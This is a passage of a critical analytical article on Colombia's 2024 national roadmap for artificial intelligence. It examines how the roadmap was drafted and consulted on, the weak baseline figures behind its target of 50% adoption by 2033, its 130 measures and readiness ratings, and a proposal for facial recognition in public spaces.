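# Colombia's 2024 roadmap for developing and applying artificial intelligence

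## How the roadmap was drafted and who was consulted, 2019 to February 2024

Colombia's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MinCiencias) presented the *Hoja de Ruta para el desarrollo y aplicación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (Roadmap for the development and application of artificial intelligence in Colombia) on 12 February 2024. By 2033, when the roadmap ends, the ministry wants half of the country's organisations to be using artificial intelligence (AI). To that end it proposes 130 measures, which it calls innovation routes, in five areas: ethics and governance; education, research and innovation; data and organisations; innovative and emerging industries; and privacy, cybersecurity and defence. Yesenia Olaya Requene was minister at the time, and the credits list a working team of four, all from the ministry's Directorate of Technological Development and Innovation.

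The roadmap is one ministry's proposal, whereas a national policy in Colombia normally takes the form of a CONPES document. This difference shaped much of the roadmap's later history.

### CONPES documents and the bodies behind them

Colombian governments use CONPES documents to set policy on matters that involve several ministries. The documents are named after the council that approves them, the National Council of Economic and Social Policy (Consejo Nacional de Política Económica y Social), which the president chairs. Each document is numbered and usually contains a diagnosis, objectives and a plan of action that assigns tasks to named agencies, with deadlines and costs. The documents are not laws and Congress does not vote on them. Their tasks fall on government agencies, not on companies or citizens.

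The Departamento Nacional de Planeación's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) is a draft of the AI policy that came after the roadmap. According to a footnote on its cover, the content is not final and does not commit the government until the council approves it.

Three bodies share the work on AI. The National Planning Department (DNP) prepares CONPES documents and submits them to the council. The Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies (MinTIC) is responsible for telecommunications and digital government. MinCiencias heads the national system of science, technology and innovation, which gives it a say over research, advanced training and innovation programmes, but it cannot issue a CONPES document by itself. In *Políticas públicas ante la revolución de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, Jay, Padilla and Rodelo (2024) took it as a premise that poor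 coordination between the responsible government bodies had fragmented the work and duplicated resources. They submitted the article in October 2023, four months before the roadmap's launch.

### The earlier policies

MinCiencias presents the roadmap as a response to several earlier texts and to recommendations on AI ethics from UNESCO and the OECD.

The oldest of the Colombian texts is CONPES 3975 of 2019, the national policy for digital transformation and artificial intelligence. In a legal memorandum on its own policies, MinCiencias (2023) describes it as a list of priority actions for technology transfer and digital innovation in the public and private sectors.

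In the same year the government convened the International Mission of Wise Persons (Misión Internacional de Sabios), a panel of 47 Colombian and foreign experts, to advise on education, science and innovation. The panel's 2020 recommendations set out three national challenges, on biodiversity, sustainable production and equity, and five missions to meet them. None of the missions was devoted to AI. The recommendations came closest to the subject in one of the panel's eight fields of knowledge, "convergent technologies and industries 4.0", and in a target for digital industries to produce 3% of GDP by 2030.

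The Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence followed in March 2021. According to Universidad Externado (2025), it offered recommendations specific to the public sector and mechanisms for organisations to put ethical principles into practice.

CONPES 4069, of December 2021, is the national science, technology and innovation policy for 2022 to 2031. Its goals include making Colombia one of the three leading countries in Latin America in the field and raising spending on research and development to 1% of GDP in 2031. Its main contribution to the roadmap was the method it adopted, mission-oriented policy. In this approach, associated with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, a government builds its research and innovation policy around a mission, which is one measurable goal with a deadline. Congress then wrote the approach into the national development plan for 2022 to 2026. Article 226 of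 the plan makes missions the main basis of science policy. Its open-ended list of problems for missions to address includes the energy transition, food, health, the bioeconomy, disaster risk and peace, but not AI.

### The six-stage method

MinCiencias says it based the roadmap on its own methodological guide, *Guía metodológica para el diseño de hojas de ruta* (Tinjacá, 2023), a draft dated 11 March 2023. Tinjacá adapted the guide's six-stage method from a 2019 framework by Miedzinski, Mazzucato and Ekins.

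1. **Scope.** Officials agree on a challenge, meaning a hard problem that affects the whole of society, and derive a mission from it. They do this in one or two workshops with other ministries, the DNP and one or two outside experts. The mission must be open to a single test question: did we achieve it? One of the examples in the guide is to land a man on the moon and bring him back safely within ten years. The ministry then recruits stakeholders, at most 40 of them, from every relevant category.
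2. **Baseline.** The team reviews the evidence and draws three maps: the causes of the problem, the innovations that already exist or are emerging, and the policies in force.
3. **Vision and goals.** Stakeholders and experts settle the vision, the objectives and the time horizon, through meetings, interviews or focus groups.
4. **Innovation routes.** After a round of interviews, stakeholders attend three workshops. In the first they place each candidate innovation on a probability-impact matrix, which combines how much the innovation could contribute to the mission with how likely it is to do so by a given date. The second workshop deals with barriers and drivers, and the third picks the routes with the greatest effect.
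5. **Policy routes.** The participants design an action plan and a governance scheme for carrying out the mission.
6. **Policy learning.** The ministry lays the groundwork for reviewing the policy, and correcting it, while it is under way.

Tinjacá wrote the guide with five missions in mind: bioeconomy, hunger, energy transition, health autonomy and science for peace. AI was added later and fits the method somewhat awkwardly. A mission in this tradition sets the result and leaves the means open, so that different solutions can compete. The AI roadmap's target is the number of organisations that use a particular technology, which is closer to a means than a result.

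It is also hard to tell how closely the drafters followed the guide. MinCiencias reproduces the guide's six stages almost word for word and describes the drafting as co-creation with public and private bodies and civil society, but its chapter on method gives no dates, attendance or results for any of the workshops the guide prescribes.

The chapter contains a long table of stakeholders, which uses the guide's eight categories, from policymakers to international bodies. The table lists possible participants and does not record who took part. Parts of it look hastily adapted. Under civil society, MinCiencias places the authorities of indigenous reserves, the community councils of Black communities, Roma groups, peasant communities, consumer organisations and artists, and assigns all of them to the area of innovative and emerging industries. The interested parties listed beside them are the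 commerce ministry, manufacturers, venture capital funds, chambers of commerce and the tax authority, much the same names as in the row for the financial sector. Human rights and civil rights organisations are listed under policymakers instead.

### The experts and the participating bodies

The actual consultation had three parts: named experts, institutions and citizens.

MinCiencias names 16 experts who sent comments and suggestions. Eight came from academia, five from the public sector and three from private business. The ministry lists none as civil society. It also records which areas each expert commented on, and a count by area shows uneven coverage. The right-hand column gives the number of citizen respondents who claimed expertise in the same area. People in both groups could cover several areas.

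| Area | Experts who commented (of 16) | Citizens claiming expertise (of 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 9 | 29 (39.7%) |
| Education, research and innovation | 9 | 58 (79.5%) |
| Data and organisations | 13 | 24 (32.9%) |
| Innovative and emerging industries | 8 | 25 (34.2%) |
| Privacy, cybersecurity and defence | 2 | 14 (19.2%) |

Privacy, cybersecurity and defence received the least review, although this area covers the security forces' use of AI. Both of its expert reviewers came from the public sector. One of them, Ana Lucía Caicedo Laurido, appears as a vice-minister of MinCiencias in the credits of the ministry's September 2024 policy document, *Misión Ciencia para la Paz*.

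These 16 people were a different group from the High-Level Committee of Experts in AI, which was to advise the government on policy. MinCiencias (2024) invited applications for the committee on 13 January 2024. The call closed on 26 January, 17 days before the roadmap's launch, so the committee can have had little or no part in the drafting.

The list of participating institutions has 12 entries. Five are government bodies outside MinCiencias: the Presidency, the foreign ministry, the DNP, the education ministry and MinTIC. Another five are directorates of MinCiencias, including the one whose staff wrote the roadmap. The other two are industry associations, the Colombian Chamber of Informatics and Telecommunications (CCIT) and the Latin American Internet Association (ALAI). MinCiencias introduces the list as a selection, so other bodies may have contributed, but the list includes no civil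 society organisation, trade union or university. It also omits the defence ministry and the data protection office of the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, although the stakeholder table includes both for the privacy area.

### The 73 citizens

For the third part, MinCiencias put the draft to what it calls a citizen consultation. It asked respondents whether the mission was relevant and what they thought of the problems and objectives the drafters had identified. It also asked them to judge the probability and impact of carrying out the innovation routes. Probability and impact are the dimensions of the matrix in stage four of the guide, which Tinjacá had meant stakeholders to work through together in a workshop.

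Seventy-three people answered. MinCiencias writes that they guarantee "a broad diversity" of gender, academic background, profession and experience with AI, and that the sample ensures adequate representation across the five areas. Readers can check this against the ministry's own percentages.

The claim fails on both gender and education. Of the 73 respondents, 54 (74%) were men, 18 (24.7%) were women and one was recorded as "other". Fifty (68.5%) had postgraduate or postdoctoral training (38.4% held a master's degree, 21.9% held a doctorate and 8.2% had postdoctoral training), while one had stopped at secondary school.

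Respondents' professions and experience are harder to judge because MinCiencias does not report either. It gives the sector each person represented instead of their profession. Academia accounted for 57.5% (42 people), business and trade associations for 24.7% (18), public bodies for 11% (8) and civil society organisations for 4.1% (3). One further respondent represented a mixed technical organisation, and another was listed under citizens "with a differential approach", the Colombian term for attention to groups with particular needs. The ministry also lists the areas in which respondents claimed expertise, but not how much expertise they had.

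About 8.5% of those who answered the question on ethnicity identified as indigenous, Black, Afro-Colombian, Afro-descendant or Raizal (the Afro-Caribbean people of the San Andrés archipelago). The percentages imply six people out of 71. MinCiencias gives no breakdown by age, income or region, so readers cannot tell whether anyone outside the large cities took part.

Estimating the likely impact of a technical measure takes some knowledge of the subject, and 50 people with postgraduate research degrees or master's-level training may well have improved the draft. The ministry reports that they made technical suggestions and proposed new innovation routes. However, the exercise provides very little evidence of what Colombians in general think of the mission, and the word "citizen" overstates how representative the sample was.

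In its account of the consultation, MinCiencias describes who responded but not what they answered. It also gives no dates, does not reproduce the questionnaire and does not explain how it found the respondents. No separate report with these details has come to light. MinCiencias did publish such a report for a consultation on its annual action plans, which opened on 18 January 2024. That document, written for the general public, gives the starting date and the results.

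No published criticism of this consultation has surfaced either, nor has any reply from the ministry. A report by the digital rights organisation Fundación Karisma examines public consultations on AI regulation in Colombia more generally. Its chapter on how participants saw them is headed "between exclusion and disincentive".

### The launch and the roadmap's legal status

MinCiencias presented the finished text at a half-day forum at the National University of Colombia on 12 February 2024. The programme, MinCiencias' *Lanzamiento de la Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), allotted half an hour to the minister's presentation, 45 minutes to a panel on the roadmap and 15 minutes to audience questions. The panellists were the DNP's director of digital development, the presidential adviser on digital transformation and two professors, Carlos Cobos and Fabio González, both among the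 16 experts. A vice-minister of MinCiencias moderated.

The speakers on a second panel, about experiences with legislation, were a former member of the Dutch parliament, the acting director of Karisma, and two more of the consulted experts, Juan David Gutiérrez and Andrés Aguilera. The programme lists no speaker from MinTIC.

MinCiencias' *Colombia ya cuenta con una Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the press release issued that day, calls the roadmap a strategic document that will guide the national government's policies, actions and decisions. In the forum programme, the ministry called it a fundamental "input" for developing AI policies and strategies. The second description is more accurate. No resolution or decree adopting the roadmap has come to light, and without one, nothing seems to oblige another ministry, or a later minister of science, to follow it. MinCiencias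 calls the text a "living document" that it intends to keep revising.

The ministry was planning a more formal process for its other roadmaps. On 29 December 2023, six weeks before the launch, it approved the justification for a draft act to regulate the roadmaps of its five missions; the justification does not mention AI. One of the five, Science for Peace, became National Policy Document No. 2405 on 3 September 2024. The AI roadmap has no such number and was instead to become official through a CONPES document. At the launch, Olaya announced that MinCiencias and MinTIC would ask the DNP for help preparing one.

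## The diagnosis and the target for 2033

To justify its target of 50% AI adoption by 2033, MinCiencias compares a "current" Colombian rate of 21% with a Latin American average of 42%. However, the 21% dates from 2019, and the 42% is a worldwide figure for large companies. DANE, the national statistics office, found that only about 9% of Colombian firms used AI in 2022.

### Adoption, ethics and sustainability

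MinCiencias builds the roadmap on three themes. It defines the first, adoption, as the process of accepting, integrating and using new technologies to improve quality of life, productivity and the processes that affect society. Governments adopt AI by using it in their operations and policies, and companies by using it in their operations and production. The ministry does not say how much use counts as adoption, which matters because the mission depends on counting adopters. A factory that controls its production line with machine learning has clearly adopted AI, but it is unclear whether a shopkeeper who drafts letters with a chatbot has.

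For the public sector, MinCiencias cites a database by Juan David Gutiérrez, one of the 16 experts consulted, and his colleagues. It describes 113 systems that make or support decisions in Colombian public bodies. The database is useful evidence of what the state already runs, but it does not give the share of public bodies that use AI.

The ministry uses IBM's definition of AI ethics as moral principles and guidelines for the design and results of AI systems. It adds three principles from the Belmont Report, a US text on research with human subjects. These are respect for persons, which includes informed consent; beneficence, or avoiding harm; and justice, or distributing benefits and burdens fairly.

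MinCiencias defines sustainability as meeting present needs without compromising those of future generations, with environmental, economic and social sides. It considers deploying AI with energy-inefficient methods unviable, but its definition includes no measure of efficiency.

### The nine principles, and one of them in detail

MinCiencias also restates the nine principles of the 2021 Ethical Framework:

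1. transparency and explanation
2. privacy
3. human control of an AI system's decisions
4. security
5. responsibility
6. non-discrimination
7. inclusion
8. the prevailing rights of children and adolescents
9. social benefit

Each principle has three levels: data, algorithms and practices. Suppose, for example, that a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software firm, which trained it on records from a data company, and the system wrongly rejects an applicant. Under the general principle of responsibility, all three companies share responsibility for the harm unless someone proves that only one of them was at fault.

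- **Data.** All those who collected and processed the records share responsibility for their integrity and for the purpose of the processing. None of them can shift it entirely onto another.
- **Algorithms.** The software firm answers for the model's criteria and results. Its responsibility stops at implementation, where the bank answers for the decisions it makes with the system.
- **Practices.** The companies must agree who is responsible for what, from design to implementation, and each must divide the duties clearly within its own teams.

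The general principle would let the applicant hold the whole chain responsible, while the rule on algorithms points to the bank as the responsible party. MinCiencias does not explain which prevails.

It is also unclear which principles an organisation must follow for its adoption of AI to count as ethical. In the mission chapter, the ministry refers to the OECD and UNESCO principles, not to the nine. The lists overlap a good deal, but an organisation would still need to know which one applies.

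### Sixth place in Latin America

Much of the diagnosis comes from the 2023 Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence produced with support from regional bodies, including the Inter-American Development Bank. Colombia ranked sixth of the 12 countries in the index, which scores each country on three dimensions: enabling factors (infrastructure, data and talent); research, development and adoption; and governance.

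The main weakness is computing capacity. According to MinCiencias' summary of the index, the region has plenty of data but too little capacity to process it and train models. Connection speeds are uneven, and countries have done poorly at investing in computing and moving to cloud services. AI skills are also less common than in the rest of the world, and programmes to retrain workers are missing. Emigration of researchers is a smaller problem because it affects no more than 5% of the academic community, and most of those who leave return.

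These findings describe Latin America as a whole, and MinCiencias applies them to Colombia with few national figures. It does report that secondary school was the highest level of education for 53% of Colombia's manufacturing employees, and that only 13% of the country's research groups worked on convergent technologies or the digital technologies of "industry 4.0".

The ministry is often more optimistic than its evidence justifies. It calls Colombia a regional leader and a global reference point for responsible AI, citing 17th place among 50 countries in a 2021 index of AI and democratic values. That index concerns policy and rights, so a country can rank well in it despite having weak computing infrastructure and without leading in AI adoption.

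MinCiencias says it designed the five areas to address Colombia's weaknesses in the ILIA. Yet computing capacity has no area of its own, and none of the five specific objectives mentions it.

### DANE's survey of firms

The roadmap's best evidence on Colombian companies comes from a technology module in DANE's 2022 business survey, the Encuesta Pulso Empresarial. It covered more than 8,500 firms in commerce, manufacturing, services and construction. About 9% were using at least one AI technology in October 2022.

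| Type of AI technology | Share of firms using it |
|---|---|
| Automating workflows or assisting decisions | 5.6% |
| Identifying objects or people in images | 4.1% |
| Analysing written language | 3.7% |
| Machine learning for data analysis | 3.1% |

The shares add up to more than 9% because some firms used several types. The most common motive was to organise administrative processes, and the main barriers were the cost of the technology and lack of experience with it. Many firms had not taken much simpler steps. 69% used the internet and digital platforms, 14% invested in software equipment and digital solutions, and 7% did research and development.

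DANE's survey has two limits as a baseline for the mission. It covers only firms, but the mission also includes public bodies and other organisations. DANE also conducted it just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it misses the spread of chatbots that followed. Still, DANE asked many Colombian firms about specific technologies, which makes the survey a much better starting point than the figure MinCiencias chose.

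### The mission and its five objectives

The mission is for 50% of Colombia's organisations to have adopted AI by 2033 and to use it responsibly, ethically and sustainably. MinCiencias sets one specific objective for each area.

| Area | Problem | Objective | Colombian baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | Low public understanding of AI and low trust in it | Build understanding and trust by making 100% of applications protect privacy and be transparent, responsible and fair | None for applications |
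| Education, research and innovation | Weak AI skills and little gender diversity | Raise the participation of women and under-represented groups by 50% | None |
| Data and organisations | No ethical and governance frameworks in AI applications | Bring 100% of data governance in AI under ethical and legal principles | None |
| Innovative and emerging industries | Low adoption in companies, industry and government | Increase adoption in 50% of companies and government sectors | 21% (2019) or 9% of firms (2022) |
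| Privacy, cybersecurity and defence | Few AI solutions that improve wellbeing | Develop AI solutions to social, economic and environmental problems | None, and no numerical target |

The objective on women and under-represented groups shows why a baseline matters. If women held 20% of AI jobs, a 50% rise in their share would bring it to 30%. But if the ministry means a 50% rise in the number of women, their share could stay at 20% while the whole field grew by half. MinCiencias does not say which it means, or whether participation refers to jobs, courses or research. It cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, according to which women earned 21.3% of new AI doctorates in 2021, but does not present this as a Colombian figure.

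For its objective on trust, MinCiencias names low public confidence as the problem, yet it quotes a finding from the same report that 64% of Colombian respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Both claims can be true, since people may like a product without understanding it. But the ministry offers no Colombian evidence of low trust, and its 100% target applies to the quality of applications, not to public opinion.

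Other objectives have wording problems. "Increase adoption in 50% of companies" could mean that half of companies should use AI, as in the mission, or that half should use more of it than they do now. The objective for privacy, cybersecurity and defence doesn't mention any of these topics.

### The 21%, the 42% and the 47%

MinCiencias names IBM's Global AI Adoption Index 2023 as its baseline and reports that 42% of organisations worldwide and 47% in Latin America were deploying AI. One page later, the ministry gives 42% as the Latin American average and concludes that a target of 50% would make Colombia a leader in the region. With the correct figure of 47%, Colombia's target for 2033 is only three points above the region's reported level in 2023, so Colombia would lead only if its neighbours almost stopped adopting AI.

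A larger problem with the IBM figures is that the 42% covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees, according to IBM's *Data Suggests Growth in Enterprise Adoption of AI is Due to Widespread* (2024), the press release for the 2023 index. MinCiencias does not mention this restriction and instead describes the full survey, which covered 8,584 IT professionals at companies with more than one employee and had a margin of error of one percentage point. The report on large companies, IBM (2023), covers only 2,342 of these professionals, all managers or more senior staff, with between 92 and 316 from each market.

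If IBM treated its six Latin American countries as one market, as its list suggests, the regional result comes from at most 316 respondents. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, more than the gap between 42% and 47%. IBM's announcement of the regional results, *empresas de Latinoamérica aceleraron el uso de Inteligencia Artificial en 67%* (2024), also describes organisations with more than 1,000 employees and does not give the 47% figure.

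*La difusión de la inteligencia artificial en una economía emergente*, a study of Colombian manufacturers, found that larger firms were more likely to adopt AI. MinCiencias also notes that businesses with fewer than ten employees face financial, human and organisational barriers. An adoption rate for companies with more than 1,000 employees is therefore weak evidence about half of all organisations in Colombia.

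The origin of the 21% is harder to trace. MinCiencias attributes it to IBM's index for 2019 and describes it as Colombia's adoption "with respect to" five other Latin American countries. No known IBM publication gives this figure for Colombia. IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index 2021* (2021) polled 1,000 people across the six countries as a single block and gives no rate for Colombia. It does report a figure of 21%, but as the worldwide share of IT professionals who said their company was deploying AI across the business. The next edition, IBM (2022), also treated Latin America as one block of 1,000 people.

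DANE's own data for 2019 also cast doubt on the 21% figure. Its *Encuesta de Tecnologías de la Información y las Comunicaciones en Empresas* (2021) gives the percentage of firms in each industry that used AI in some technological tool or solution, with rates including 7.5%, 9%, 12.6%, 17.9% and 23.7%. The national average could be 21% only if most firms were in the industries with the highest rates.

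### How fast adoption would have to grow

The growth Colombia needs depends on the baseline. Starting from 21% in 2024, it would need to gain 29 percentage points in nine years, or about 3.2 points a year, multiplying the share of adopters by about two and a half. Starting from DANE's 9%, it would need to gain 41 points, or about 4.6 a year, multiplying the share by more than five.

Both calculations treat an old figure as if it were the rate in 2024. Measured from the year of each baseline, adoption would have to rise by 2.1 percentage points a year from 2019 or 3.7 from 2022. The two baselines cannot sensibly be treated as one series, because adoption would then have fallen from 21% in 2019 to 9% in 2022.

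Neither calculation covers the second part of the mission, responsible use. In IBM's 2023 results, which MinCiencias quotes, 44% of companies were developing ethical AI policies and 27% were taking steps to reduce bias. If Colombia reached 50% adoption and 44% of adopters had an ethics policy, only 22% of all organisations would use AI and have such a policy. The mission gives no rule for whether adopters without one count.

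### A newer figure from 2025

By May 2025, The Standard CIO (2025), a trade publication, had reported a much higher rate from a Microsoft study, which found that 66% of Colombia's micro, small and medium-sized firms were already using AI. Taken at face value, this would put smaller firms past the 50% mark eight years early, and larger firms would probably be further ahead.

The 9% and 66% figures are not directly comparable. DANE counted firms that used at least one of a set of specified technologies, while the reported Microsoft figure is for firms "making use of" AI, which could include occasional use of a chatbot. Microsoft also sells AI products and has an interest in showing that they are widespread. Some of the rise is surely real, because chatbots have made AI much cheaper and easier to try since DANE's survey. Repeating DANE's 2022 questions would measure growth better, though MinCiencias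 would still have to decide what counts as adoption and what makes it responsible.

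## The 130 measures, the action plan and the monitoring

To reach its 2033 target, MinCiencias proposes 130 innovation routes, five in each of 26 themes. They range from doctoral scholarships to tsunami simulations. The ministry does not give any of them a responsible body, a cost or a deadline. Its action plan, which should have narrowed the list, repeats 16 of the 26 themes and does not rank them.

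### The readiness ratings

MinCiencias gives a technology readiness level (TRL) for 105 of the routes. This engineering scale runs from 1, for a basic principle that researchers have observed, to 9, for a technology proven in use. Level 4 usually means that a technology works in the laboratory, and level 7 that a prototype works in real conditions. The ministry does not define the levels or say who assigned them.

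| Area | Routes | Lowest and highest rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 1–25 | No ratings | None |
| Education, research and innovation | 26–50 | 2 to 7 | 5 |
| Data and organisations | 51–75 | 6 to 9 | 9 |
| Innovative and emerging industries | 76–100 | 4 to 9 | 6 |
| Privacy, cybersecurity and defence | 101–130 | 3 to 6 | 5 |

The scale suits devices and software but fits many of the other measures badly. The ministry gives customised chatbots a 9, which is reasonable for a product that companies already sell. It gives scholarships and subsidies for AI training a 2, the rating for an early laboratory idea. Joint conferences between universities, companies and the state also get a 2, although they require no new technology.

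The ministry seems to have used the ratings to measure two different things, so readers cannot compare them across areas. The high ratings make sense only as a measure of how mature the technology is worldwide. Demand forecasting, automated inventory management and delivery routing all get a 9, although few of the Colombian firms in DANE's survey used any AI. The low ratings might instead describe how far Colombia has put a measure into practice. The 2 for scholarships would then mean that the country offers few AI scholarships.

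Consistent ratings would have been useful because mature and experimental technologies need different kinds of support. For a product at level 9, the remaining obstacles are price, skills and awareness, and a government can help with credit or training, whereas a technology at level 3 still needs research. MinCiencias says the data and organisations area emphasises research, development and innovation, even though it rates 14 of the area's 25 routes at level 9.

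### Ethics and governance: routes 1 to 25

The first area has five themes: research on ethics and regulation, ethics in automated decisions, citizen participation in AI policy, ethical audits, and ethics education.

Route 3 proposes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies test new products under special rules. Decree 1732 of 2021 already gave Colombia a legal basis for these, and the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce had designed a sandbox for privacy in AI projects. MinCiencias describes both in its diagnosis but does not explain what route 3 would add.

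Route 9 is a "right to clear explanations" of automated decisions. For example, if a public body used an algorithm to refuse someone a benefit, that person could ask why. An enforceable right would need a legal basis, which the roadmap cannot supply, and the ministry does not say what kind of rule it has in mind.

Route 17 proposes a national body or committee to support ethical audits of AI systems. The theme's description goes further, calling for independent bodies to audit sensitive applications periodically. Neither passage specifies whether an auditor could demand access to a company's system or stop a harmful one.

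None of these routes has a readiness level. The ministry rates similar measures elsewhere, which weakens the argument that the scale has no place in ethics. The ministry rates ethical audits of data (route 53) at 6 but does not rate ethical audits of corporate algorithms (route 7). It also rates a platform for citizen participation in urban planning (route 120) at 6 but does not rate the equivalent platform for AI policy (route 12).

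### Education, research and innovation: routes 26 to 50

The education themes are AI in school and university curricula, research centres, training and certification, collaboration between universities and industry, and online learning platforms. MinCiencias rates continuing training for teachers (route 27) at 7, infrastructure for research centres (route 31) at 4, and doctoral scholarships at Colombian universities (route 33) at 3.

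The ministry wants the scholarships to help Colombia produce technology for local problems rather than only consume foreign products. It argues that funding doctorates at home would also strengthen the country's research institutions. It does not say how many scholarships it wants or in which fields.

Neither the 25 routes nor the descriptions of the five themes mention women or under-represented groups, although the area's objective is to raise their participation. Scholarships could help if the ministry reserved some for women or recruited in poorer regions, but it proposes no such measures. More course places might train more people without changing the gender balance.

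### Data and organisations: routes 51 to 75

The third area has a similar gap between its objective, ethical data governance, and its routes. One theme, the ethical management of data, addresses the objective directly. It includes privacy by design, or building data protection into a system from the start (route 52, rated 7).

Three of the other four themes concern business applications: predictive analysis, customised software and supply chains. These applications include chatbots (route 64) and demand forecasting (route 66), both rated 9. Such products could help reach the mission's 50% target quickly because companies can already buy them. Apart from route 60, on ethical policies for decision-making, the routes in these themes do little for data governance.

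The last theme, the security of company data, covers predicting threats (route 71, rated 7), biometric authentication (route 72, rated 9) and preventing cyberattacks in real time (route 73, rated 7). These are the roadmap's main cybersecurity measures, although MinCiencias has a separate area with cybersecurity in its name. They focus on companies and do not cover government systems.

### Innovative and emerging industries: routes 76 to 100

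The industry themes are automation, the internet of things (networks of connected sensors and machines), 3D printing, digital twins, and energy efficiency. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a machine or process on which engineers can test changes. MinCiencias rates computer vision in industry (route 77) at 9, digital twins of industrial processes (route 91) at 6, and collaborative robots (route 76) at 4. The rating for collaborative robots is surprising, since manufacturers have sold them for years.

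Almost all of these routes are for factories and energy systems. In DANE's 2022 survey, 28% of the firms were manufacturers, while 65% were in commerce or services. None of the routes covers government, although the area's objective includes it. The routes also offer no finance or training to overcome the cost and inexperience that held the surveyed firms back.

Some routes overlap. Routes 80, 85 and 95 all cover predicting when a machine will fail, under three different themes. Supply-chain management appears in this area at level 6, with digital twins, and as a whole theme in the previous area at level 9. The roadmap therefore contains somewhat fewer than 130 distinct measures.

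### Privacy, cybersecurity and defence: routes 101 to 130

The fifth area is the largest, with six themes and 30 routes, but its contents do not match its name. Five themes deal with natural resources, waste, air and water quality, urban planning, and natural disasters. The sixth, smart surveillance, includes traffic monitoring and forest fire detection. Of the 30 routes, 27 concern the environment, cities or disasters, and none of the 30 deals with privacy.

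MinCiencias offers a partial explanation in its diagnosis. It argues that climate change makes crime easier by damaging critical infrastructure and hampering military units, and that the security forces help protect ecosystems from illegal crops, mining and logging. This reasoning fits the detection of illegal activity in forests (route 101, rated 5) and patrol drones (route 105, rated 6), but it is hard to extend to a mobile app with recycling information (route 109, rated 6).

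The routes cover military AI much less than the diagnosis does. In the diagnosis, the ministry lists seven uses outlined by Colombia's armed forces, including simulations and threat prediction, and discusses autonomous weapons and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when a machine selects a target. The route closest to military use is an autonomous system for maritime surveillance (route 128, rated 4). No route proposes rules for weapons or for the armed forces' use of AI.

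### Facial recognition in public spaces

The smart surveillance theme contains the roadmap's most intrusive proposal. MinCiencias wants to use smart cameras, video analysis and facial recognition to improve emergency response and surveillance in "strategic areas". The related measure is route 126, smart cameras in public spaces, which the ministry rates 4. The route's title does not mention facial recognition, but the theme's description does, and the ministry repeats that description in the action plan.

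Facial recognition software converts each face in an image into a set of numbers and compares those numbers with stored records to find a match. To find one wanted person in a crowd, the software has to scan everyone who passes.

This is difficult to reconcile with the privacy principle that the ministry restates from the 2021 Ethical Framework:

- **Data.** Organisations must obtain authorisation to use personal information and explain the purpose. A camera operator cannot realistically ask every passer-by.
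- **Algorithms.** Designers should avoid basing decisions on personal characteristics and should use only the personal information a system needs. Facial recognition identifies people by a personal characteristic and processes the faces of many people who are of no interest to the police.
- **Practices.** Organisations should analyse the effects on privacy and manage the risks. The ministry attaches no such analysis to route 126.

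The principle also prohibits "differential profiling", which means treating people differently based on statistical criteria applied to groups. Whether the cameras would break this rule depends on how the authorities used them, since searching for a named fugitive would be different from flagging people who resemble a supposed type of offender.

The ministry names no law that might authorise the scanning in place of individual consent. It also does not define "strategic areas", though the term is narrower than public space in general, and sets no limit on how long operators could keep the images. Its ethics routes include audits of sensitive applications, which could cover the cameras, but the ministry does not link the audits to them.

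No published criticism or defence of this proposal has been found. Digital rights organisations in the region have opposed facial recognition more generally. *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, Venturini and Garay's survey of its spread, is subtitled "trends in the implementation of a perverse technology". One of the reviewers came from Fundación Karisma.

### The action plan

MinCiencias says it used the expert and citizen consultations to set priorities in each area, but it publishes no scores for the routes. The resulting plan takes a different form in each area.

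| Area | Original themes in the plan | Other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 5 of 5 | 13 international recommendations; "automate routine tasks" |
| Education, research and innovation | None | 10 new routes |
| Data and organisations | 2 of 5 | 6 short entries, such as speech understanding and risk modelling |
| Innovative and emerging industries | 3 of 5 | None |
| Privacy, cybersecurity and defence | 6 of 6 | 2 threats |

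In ethics and governance, the ministry reports that all five themes were of high impact and suggests exploring them all. It then repeats 13 recommendations on AI in the public sector that it had already reproduced in its diagnosis. They come from a 2022 report by the OECD and CAF, the development bank of Latin America. One advises governments to develop national AI strategies and roadmaps. Three refer to matters identified "in the present report", which originally meant the 2022 report but now appears to mean the roadmap. Few of the 13 are specific enough to serve as actions.

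The ten education routes came out of the consultation and include educational chatbots, intelligent tutoring systems, automated assessment of writing, and a "dual teacher" model that pairs a human teacher with an AI teacher. All ten use AI to teach, whereas the original themes were mainly about training people in AI and doing research on it. The ministry describes the ten as additions, so the original 25 may still stand, but it does not say which of them matter most. The new routes have no numbers or readiness levels, and none mentions women or under-represented groups.

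The plan is most selective on data and industry. For industry, the ministry keeps automation, digital twins and energy efficiency, and leaves out the internet of things and 3D printing. For data, it keeps customised software and supply chains. The themes it omits include ethical data management, which is the only data theme that directly serves the area's objective. They also include company data security, which contains most of the roadmap's cybersecurity measures.

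The fifth area covers cybersecurity again, but only lists two problems, "cyberattacks and lack of protocols" and "illegal penetration of AI and adversarial attacks". An adversarial attack is an input designed to make an AI system fail. The ministry does not say how to address either problem. The rest of the list repeats the descriptions of all six themes, so the plan sets no priorities among topics such as waste, earthquakes and surveillance cameras.

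### Missing duties, costs and dates

MinCiencias summarizes its method as six stages, the fifth of which should produce a governance scheme and an action plan for carrying out the mission. The roadmap has a chapter called "action plan" but no governance scheme. MinCiencias does not specify who would coordinate the ministries, settle disagreements between them or decide to drop a failed route.

Route 33 provides for doctoral scholarships, but the roadmap does not specify who pays for them, how many to award each year, how much each is worth or when the first call for applications opens. An official would need this information to carry out the route. The other 129 routes lack the same kind of detail, so nobody can add up the cost of the programme or establish that a measure is late.

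MinCiencias could reasonably defend these omissions because it was already planning a CONPES document on AI, which could supply the details later. But the ministry also calls the roadmap a "policy" that applies from 2024 to 2033, and it scheduled the first monitoring report for June 2024, only four months after the launch, even though there was little to monitor without assigned tasks.

### Monitoring from June 2024 to December 2033

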